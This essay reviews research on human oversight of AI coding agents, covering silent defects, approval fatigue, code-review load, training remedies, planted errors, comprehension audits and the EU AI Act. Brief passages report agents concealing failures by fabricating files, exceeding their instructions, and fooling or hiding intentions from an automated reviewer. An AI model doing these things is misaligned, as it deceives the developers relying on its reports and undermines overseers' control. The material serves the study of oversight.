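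Spot checks are unreliable when an agent takes many steps. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps per task and gets each one right 99% of the time. If it doesn't correct its errors later, about 40% of its tasks will contain at least one. If a task contains a single error, a developer who inspects five steps at random has a 10% chance of seeing it.

Requests for permission show little of the agent's state. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that they display a command rather than its effects on the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains. Of 290 problem reports analysed in the paper, 105 involved weaknesses in user review. In 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was too uninformative. (Some reports involved both.)

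The developer may also rely on the agent's own summary. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files. Even an accurate summary may not help, because an agent that misread the request can correctly describe a solution to the wrong problem.

### The silent-defect experiment

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people find defects when nothing alerts them. Thirty-six people who knew basic Python each used a coding agent for six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first solution was correct for one task, visibly failed the automatic checks for another, and passed them with a silent defect for the third.

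Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality. In one task, the program had to total members' charges and refunds, but the defective version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but testing a $20 charge followed by a $20 refund would, because the total should be zero.

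Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Half of the agent's first solutions that passed the checks were wrong, so passing was much weaker evidence of correctness than many participants assumed.

The researchers traced how far each participant got:

| Stage reached | Number of tasks |
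|---|---|
| Had a silent defect | 71 |
| Participant checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Participant checked a risk related to the requirements | 40 |
| The check produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant resolved it | 26 |

Participants resolved two more defects by other routes, such as reading the code. Most of those who failed had tried to check, but many only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In five cases they had evidence of the defect in front of them and did not recognise it, much as people in the earlier laboratory studies looked at a gauge without noticing the fault.

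Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code, so the difference does not show that five more minutes of checking would have been enough. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they succeeded (62% against 43%), probably because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure, so a camera like the one in Ford's cars might do little to show whether a developer is reviewing code properly.

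A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects that immediately followed a visible failure (50%), but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a single success may have restored participants' trust.

However, participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If extra caution had simply worn off, their success rate should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. Only six people had a correct task in between, so differences in ability may explain much of the result.

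Feedback appears to have had a larger effect. After participants saw how their first-round solutions had performed, they resolved 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Their confidence hardly changed. Practice may also have helped, and one participant said the feedback had made them suspect a trap.

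The 39% average depends heavily on the defects the researchers chose, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The tasks were also short, and one participant found them low-stakes. Most participants (23 of 36) rated themselves as intermediate programmers. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of their silent defects and the six beginners 17%. Experts working on their own code might do better still, but they would also have much more code to check and probably fewer defects to keep them suspicious.

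### Approval fatigue

Developers who receive hundreds of permission requests may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of requests. The company later put the figure at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most commands that AI agents propose are safe, so a high acceptance rate does not prove that the people reviewing them are careless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer, which cannot get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. To measure carelessness, researchers need to include requests that they know a careful person should reject.

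Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers review an AI agent's requests without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Most testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so fatigue cannot be the main explanation. The test put none of their own files at risk, and developers might be more careful when their own files are at stake. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells an alternative to manual approval.

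Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of agents' plans but only 3% of individual requests. A plan describes the whole approach before the agent has done the work, so a developer can judge and change it more easily. But people may also reject a plan as a matter of taste, so the difference does not show that they are better at spotting danger in plans.

In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules let any Python program run, and such a program can do almost anything on a computer. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules inside OpenAI, including one that always let the agent start another copy of itself without restrictions.

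In Anthropic's usage data, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. As they gain experience, users seem to move from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong, which takes less effort but works only for problems they notice.

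### Who still reads the code?

Developers usually submit a code change as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on and approve before the change joins the program's main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered it to double output with AI. Ten months later, the average number of pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

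The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because it also had more active developers, while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture:

| Human review | Per 100 pull requests before the order | Equivalent number in April 2026 |
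|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more code than before, but about nine times as many changes went through with no human review. By then, AI tools reviewed most pull requests. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month. They found that reviewers were about as likely to look at the ones labelled as AI-written as the others, and left slightly more comments on the AI-labelled ones. This suggests that more changes went unreviewed because reviewers had too much to read, rather than because they trusted AI code too much.

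*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also found that human comments per thousand lines of code fell by about half from early 2024, both for pull requests with detectable AI use and for those without. People still reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor.

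There is some evidence that individual reviewers become more lenient towards agents over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in open-source projects during 2025. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, and comments per review fell by 22%. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period.

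Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. Their stronger evidence is that approval depended more on a reviewer's own experience than on the date, whereas improvements in the agents should have made the date matter more. They also found that people commented less as they approved more, but better code would have the same effect. They had no direct measure of code quality, so they could not rule out that the agents had improved.

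### Would reversions reveal slow harm?

In the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. That is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but reversions are a poor measure of harm that builds up slowly. To reverse a change, a team has to notice a problem, trace it to that change and remove the change without breaking anything else. Teams can often do this when software crashes straight after a release. But a security hole may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it, and badly organised code can slow down later work without failing. Once other code depends on a bad change, developers may have to repair it instead of reversing it.

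The researchers also looked for bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change. The change's author was no more likely to submit a fix in the same repository than a new feature. But two weeks is a short time in which to find hidden defects. If such defects surface at a constant rate and take six months on average, only about 7% will appear within two weeks.

He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old defects, or they may have been repairing new ones that AI had introduced. He and colleagues could not tell which, and the earlier research they cite on the quality of AI-assisted code is also mixed. Some studies found growing complexity, but a controlled experiment did not find the code harder to maintain. A better test would track defects, security incidents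 and the time needed for later changes over several years.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. In their account, people face so many decisions that they approve work they have not properly examined. As people delegate more, they get less practice at the work and at critical thinking, so they become worse at spotting errors. If companies train agents on people's approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to approve, which would weaken oversight further.

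The evidence differs considerably from step to step:

| Step | Evidence from people supervising agents | Older or less direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People approve work without examining it properly | Anthropic's dangerous-command test and the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues | Experiments on automation complacency |
| Their scrutiny declines with repeated approvals | The fall from 17% to 5% within sessions, and perhaps the trend found by Yu and colleagues | Studies of long periods of monitoring |
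| They lose the skill to judge the work | Mostly people's own reports | Pilots' loss of navigation skills, and studies of people writing essays with AI |
| Training on poor approvals makes agents harder to oversee | No direct demonstration | Users' preference for AI models that agree with them |

The third step is crucial because tired reviewers can recover after a break, but people who have lost a skill need to relearn it. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their coding skills were "getting rusty". In the main experiment, better programmers found more silent defects, so a loss of programming skill would probably weaken oversight. But people with more experience of agents did no worse than others. This is only weak evidence against the argument, since the study was small and people had chosen how much to use agents. A proper test would measure the same developers' ability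 to find defects before and after months of working with agents.

It is also unclear whether oversight itself erodes developers' skills. A developer who carefully reads an agent's code still practises reading code, and may learn from it as she would from a colleague's. Someone who delegates everything and reads nothing gets neither benefit. If skills decline through lack of practice, closer oversight might preserve them, and it would be misleading to blame oversight for the decline. Researchers could test this by comparing developers who delegate similar amounts of work but review it with different degrees of care.

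Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that they must authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. The silent-defect experiment gives the objection some support, because participants got better at checking between rounds of a single session. But they had just seen which of their solutions had failed, whereas a developer at work may never find out about the defects she misses.

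### Is reviewing every step a waste of time?

Critics of step-by-step approval argue that developers should rely on tests, automated checks and reversible actions, and save their attention for the few decisions that need it. Anthropic's experiment supports this view. Its automated checker blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers rejected only six of those it missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

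OpenAI's system relies on a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking for approval. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. A separate AI agent reviewed the other 720 and rejected seven. The original agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The user therefore had three requests to read instead of 720, and could read each one much more carefully.

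When the reviewer wrongly approves a dangerous action, the user never sees it. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests for approval do not lead to safe behaviour, but points out that Anthropic's checker still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and that it may not catch an agent that is deliberately hiding its intentions. A developer who knows that another system is checking may also check less carefully, as the Royal Majesty's officers did when they relied on their backup alarm.

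Tests are similarly limited because they catch only the mistakes somebody thought to test for. In the silent-defect experiment, passing tests helped convince people that bad code was good. Asking the same agent to write more tests may not solve this. If the agent wrongly treats a refund as a cancelled charge, it may write a test that checks for the wrong total, and the code will pass. The test then has the same error as the code, just as the Royal Majesty's position alarm had the same error as the GPS receiver.

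Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, propose that users supervise the outcome of a task instead of the agent's steps. When a user asks an agent to postpone a meeting, the paper's system, TaskVM, shows the requested date, the records that must not change, such as a flight booking, and the calendar's current contents. A separate AI model checks the screen before TaskVM marks the task as complete. TaskVM also shows whether the user can reverse each action, only compensate for it, or do neither.

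In a controlled study of 37 people, participants trusted this system more than a chat interface and felt better able to recover from problems, although the agent performed identically in both. That is encouraging for usability, but greater trust is an advantage only if people also notice more faults or recover from them more successfully, and being able to undo an action helps only if someone notices in time that it was wrong.

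The case for human review is strongest for actions that cannot be undone. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their customers depend on. This leaves developers with the rarest and most serious decisions, much as Bainbridge described in automated plants. A developer who has not followed the agent's earlier work may need to reconstruct it before she can judge its next proposed action.

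## Designs, training and rules that keep operators informed

A developer who has to reconstruct an agent's work before approving its next step might need a clearer view of what it did, a reason to keep paying attention, or less to read. These needs are separate, and meeting one can make another harder to meet. For example, an extra alarm may reveal a hidden fault, but it also gives the operator more to deal with.

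### Showing state, effort and margin

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure and stuck open, so cooling water drained away. Elish (2019) writes in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water level. Operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

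The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident found that a light on the control panel had misled the operators. The light went out when the electricity that opened a valve was switched off, so they assumed the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. The light showed only what the valve had been commanded to do, whereas a sensor on the valve would have shown its actual position. Similarly, finding a saved file is stronger evidence that an AI agent saved it than the agent's message saying so.

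A display can also show how much of its capacity a machine is using, which is the feedback Norman wanted from autopilots. In the China Airlines accident, the autopilot had turned the control wheel about 20 of a possible 22.9 degrees by 10:13:10, when the wings were still only three degrees from level. A gauge reading "87% of correction used" would have shown the trouble then, 100 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot.

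The gauge could also estimate the time left:

time to limit = (limit − present value) / rate of change

The wheel had turned 13 degrees in the previous 40 seconds, so the estimate at 10:13:10 would have been about nine seconds. The flight recorder shows the wheel at its limit 33 seconds later. The estimate is rough because it assumes a constant rate, but it would have directed attention to the right place. The drawback is another gauge to watch, and the captain had already missed the one that showed his bank angle.

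### Announcing limits in advance

Some limits are easy to announce because the designers chose them. Ford could display a message whenever a driver using BlueCruise passes 65 mph, because above that speed the cruise control ignores vehicles it has never detected moving. However, drivers who pass 65 mph every day might stop reading the message.

Other limits depend on conditions, so the machine has to estimate how close it is to them. Helldin and colleagues (2013) ran a driving simulator study in which an automated car drove through snow and showed some drivers an estimate of its ability to keep driving itself. Those drivers took over faster when they needed to than drivers without the display, but they also spent more time looking away from the road.

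That may be a sensible way to divide attention if the car's confidence estimate is accurate, but it leaves the driver more exposed when the estimate is too high. In the BlueCruise crash in Philadelphia, the sensors detected the stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, so a confidence display could have shown high confidence until then.

### Alarms that state a likelihood

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident, according to the presidential commission, and operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Alarms for rare faults tend to be false most of the time. Suppose a machine checks itself 10,000 times and has a real fault ten of those times. An alarm sensitive enough to catch nine of the faults might also sound 190 times when there is no fault. A less sensitive setting might give only three false alarms but miss three faults.

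A likelihood alarm uses both settings. It gives an urgent warning when a fault is probable and a quieter caution when one is merely possible. With these invented numbers:

| Alarm | Times it sounds | Real faults | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm, sensitive | 199 | 9 | 5% |
| Single alarm, strict | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Likelihood alarm: warning | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Likelihood alarm: caution | 189 | 2 | 1% |

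Graded alerts separate warnings from less urgent cautions, so the operator can respond to warnings immediately and look into cautions when she has time. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested graded alerts on people doing a tracking task while monitoring a set of numbers. The alerts helped them divide their attention and did not necessarily add to their load.

The weakness is that an operator who finds 99% of cautions false, as in the last row, may learn to ignore them all. She will then catch seven out of ten faults, no more than with the strict alarm. A short laboratory experiment can't show whether operators would still check cautions after a year.

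### Training with real failures

Letting trainees see the machine fail is one remedy for operators who stop looking at their displays, a problem that better displays do not solve. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while the others were only told that failures might occur.

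Participants who had experienced missed alarms relied less on the alarms afterwards and made fewer errors of omission. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others, and were no less likely to follow a wrong one. They apparently did not take the missed alarms as a sign that the rest of the aid could fail too. In another experiment from the same Berlin laboratory, trainees who had seen the aid fail checked its diagnoses more, though not always enough.

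In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that people can follow wrong advice because they check too little, because they discount evidence that contradicts it, or because they look at that evidence without taking it in. Training people to check more may not be enough, because it addresses only the first of these causes.

They also found that failures affect people more strongly than periods of reliable operation do. That is encouraging for training, but one lesson may not last for years. In the simplified learning model based on Strickland and colleagues' work, 16 or 17 correct answers erased the effect of one failure. Real operators may remember a dramatic failure for longer. Still, an airline or hospital that relies on this method should probably repeat it with different failures each time, because pilots who rehearse only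 familiar failures seem to gain little when something new goes wrong.

### Planted errors

To remind baggage screeners that threats exist, airports use software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and then tells screeners whether they caught them. The method addresses people's well-known tendency to miss rare targets. In a laboratory search for tools among other objects, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

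In the starting case, the machine fails once in 1,000 hours, and the formula for how often the operator should check it gives an interval of about four hours. If her employer adds nine planted faults per 1,000 hours, and she minds missing them as much as real ones, her best interval falls to 1.3 hours. It would fall by the same amount if each real failure were ten times as bad for her. Planting faults therefore makes sense where other people, such as airline passengers, bear most of the loss, but it makes an operator who already bears the full loss check too often.

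Planted errors also give operators feedback that ordinary work rarely provides. In the silent-defect experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants found more defects after they learned which ones they had missed. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in the output of AI agents. If a reviewer misses one, they suggest a break, a different task or more training.

They also warn that testing reviewers with planted defects is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge performance. Reviewers might then concentrate on catching planted defects rather than real ones. If a reviewer misses a planted defect, somebody also has to remove it before it reaches a customer.

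The effect presumably lasts only while people expect more planted errors. It may not carry over to unfamiliar faults, because a screener who practises on pictures of guns gets little practice at recognising a new kind of bomb. Planting errors at a steady rate might not be enough, since people in the 1993 engine-monitoring experiment watched the program badly even when it performed consistently poorly.

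### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another way to keep people thinking is to hide the machine's advice until they have recorded their own answer. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment. It should work against a wider range of errors than failure training, because no error in the advice, whatever its kind, can influence the operator's first answer. It should also help operators catch what the machine misses, since a radiologist who searches the whole scan before seeing the AI tool's marks might find a cancer that the tool did not mark.

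In the experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, participants gave the worst ratings to the think-first designs that reduced over-reliance the most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. A hospital might therefore find that its staff dislike the prompts, and that those who don't enjoy effortful thinking, and so most need the prompts, benefit least.

Answering before seeing a system's advice does not always stop people from abandoning a correct answer. Physicians in the CORA study answered each question before they saw the system's answer, but they still switched to a wrong answer in 17 of the 48 cases in which they were right and CORA was wrong. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how many correct answers such a group would have lost.

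The method also gives up much of the time the AI was meant to save. In the earlier example, a doctor took ten minutes to diagnose a case herself, while accepting the model's advice lost nine minutes on average, so deciding first would be slightly worse than accepting everything. If an error did ten times as much damage, deciding first would save 80 minutes per case, provided she was always right and kept to her answer. This favours using the prompts only when mistakes are serious.

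It is not clear whether the benefit lasts. A reviewer who must record an opinion 200 times a day may start typing the first thing that comes to mind.

### Returning to manual work

Operators can also take back the task from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used the same engine-monitoring task as the 1993 study. People detected few of the program's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some of them then did the program's job by hand for ten minutes, and they detected significantly more failures in the remaining periods of automation. The experiment does not show whether this benefit would last until the next day.

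Manual work can also preserve skill if it practises the skill at risk. The 747 pilots had trouble keeping track of their position without the navigation computer, so more hand-flying with it switched on would not have helped them much.

Mitchell and colleagues say that people who supervise AI agents should regularly do the underlying work without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted tasks. They drew on earlier research and did not test these proposals on people supervising agents. Unaided work is slower, and sometimes riskier if the machine is better at the job. A simulator is the obvious place to practise rare and dangerous tasks.

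### Spending checks where they matter

None of this helps much if an operator has 300 changes to review and time for 30. She then has to choose which to read. Suppose an action goes wrong with probability p and does damage worth L minutes of work, and a review that takes v minutes reveals a share d of the errors. If she can then prevent the damage, each minute of review saves pdL/v minutes on average. With invented numbers:

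| Action | Chance of error | Damage | Review time | Errors revealed | Saved per minute of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting old customer records | 0.5% | 10,000 minutes | 10 minutes | 80% | 4 minutes |
| Adding refunds to a billing program | 10% | 600 minutes | 30 minutes | 50% | 1 minute |
| Rewording a help page | 5% | 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 80% | 0.2 minutes |

Reviewing the deletion is the best use of her time because, although the deletion is the least likely to go wrong, a mistake there would do so much damage. Reviewing the help page takes more time than it saves.

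Mitchell and colleagues suggest several ways to apply this principle. An organisation can specify which actions an agent may take without approval, let software check whatever doesn't require judgement, and group related changes so that the reviewer sees them together. If the system misclassifies a script that deletes records as a routine command, the script won't be sent to the reviewer, so she should also read a small random sample of the actions that the system treats as harmless.

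### Comprehension audits

A team can approve every important change and still stop understanding the program as a whole. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes testing teams' understanding directly at companies that develop advanced AI. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and call in the people responsible at short notice. They must explain what it does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI to find and display material but not to produce answers.

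The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. At least one person has to understand each important part of the work, but nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers in general often cannot. The auditors assess what people understood when they approved the work, so studying it afterwards does not count.

If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases.

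Auditors would examine only a sample. If a share f of all work would fail, the number of random audits needed to find at least one failure with probability q is

n = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − f)

If 25% of the work would fail an audit (f = 25%), a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (q = 99%) requires 17 audits. If only 5% would fail, it requires 90. The proposal calls 17 audits a quarter modest. But passing all 17 would be only limited reassurance, because there is a 5% chance of that result even if about 16% of the work would fail. Auditors can improve their chances of finding failures by choosing work that shows signs of neglect, such as very little human review.

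No company has tried comprehension audits. In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, which the proposal cites, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. The prospect of an audit might therefore improve oversight. It might also lead people to cram, and auditors who depend on a company for income or access may hesitate to fail it. More fundamentally, people who can explain a program may not be good at finding its defects. A developer might describe a refund system's design perfectly and still miss the line of code that ignores refunds.

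### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include many systems used in hiring, education and credit scoring, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

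According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee the system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article names as automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
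- stop it safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organisation that uses the system, which the law calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police, border and asylum work.

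These duties do not apply yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, postponed the rules in 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June.

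The delay was partly due to late technical standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement, but by October 2026 only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendments mainly provided more time and left the law's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

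### Is awareness enough?

The law's treatment of automation bias has a different weakness, which is that knowing about a bias does not remove it. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, telling people that failures might occur protected them less than experiencing failures did. The physicians in Pakistan also followed flawed advice despite their training.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, fear that providers will treat the Article 14 duty on automation bias as a requirement to include a notice. They argue that the article calls for effective oversight, so a provider should have to show that its measures work. They point out that the provider controls the interface and instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, training and working conditions that contribute to the bias. Article 14 mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, although Laux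 and Ruschemeier think a court could read a similar duty into the deployer's.

Enforcement would be difficult. A single wrong decision cannot prove automation bias, because careful people also make mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what information overseers received and when they approved each decision. It would be easy to identify a clerk who approved 400 loan refusals at four-second intervals, but the records would be much less useful if the clerk had spent two minutes on each.

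### Who takes the blame?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes a more fundamental criticism of these laws. After surveying 41 such policies, he concluded that people are unable to perform the oversight the policies require. In his view, the policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause. He would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports its oversight plan, and to submit both for public review before using the algorithm.

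Elish describes how the person overseeing an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident over which she had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation. After the Three Mile Island accident, the press blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but notes that managers had ignored recurring problems with the clogged equipment that set it off, and that the control room gave the operators wrong information.

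In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The NTSB found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and it criticised Uber for lacking adequate ways to counter its operators' automation complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She could have watched the road, so she bears some responsibility, but the company had given her a job that people are known to do badly.

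How much blame an operator deserves depends on what the operator could have known and done. The Miami controllers whose frozen radar looked normal had no sign of the failure, so blaming them would make no sense. The last officer on the Royal Majesty's bridge heard his lookouts report white water ahead and had time to respond. A radiologist who misses a cancer that her AI tool left unmarked falls between these cases. The cancer is visible on the image, but the hospital chose the tool and set how many images she must read an hour.

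Comprehension audits could also create scapegoats, so the proposal makes understanding a collective duty and rules out disciplining individuals. That protection would depend on managers keeping to it after a serious failure.

### Testing whether oversight works

The best reply to Green is to treat oversight as a part of the system that engineers can test, like a car's brakes. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Under this definition, an overseer who is present, trained and aware of automation bias is still ineffective if harm would be no more likely or severe without her.

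Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check whether human oversight of AI meets legal requirements. An auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that overseers have been trained and have a stop button, but not that they would press it in time. In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record which errors they catch. This measures how well they oversee the system, but it takes expertise and money, and the result may not apply to another workplace or to the next version of the software. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment if the checklist answers are unclear.

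The experiment has to count the harm that overseers do as well as the harm they prevent. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. If the overseer corrects 20 of these but overturns ten correct decisions, the number of wrong decisions falls to 40, so she has helped. If she overturns 30, it rises to 60, and the system would have done better without her. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that pressure to avoid automation bias could push people towards such overcorrection.

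Measuring precisely how often overseers catch errors takes many cases. If they catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 61% and 79%. If planted errors are kept to 1% of the work, a test with 100 of them would need 10,000 cases. Smaller organisations may not have that many, so they would have to share results or rely on the provider's tests.

For some decisions, there is no agreed right answer to test against. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% fairness threshold a provider might set, yet the employer could still judge the selection fair. Even where the right answers are clear, Article 14 does not specify what share of errors an overseer must catch, so a regulator told that an overseer caught 70% would have to decide whether that was enough.
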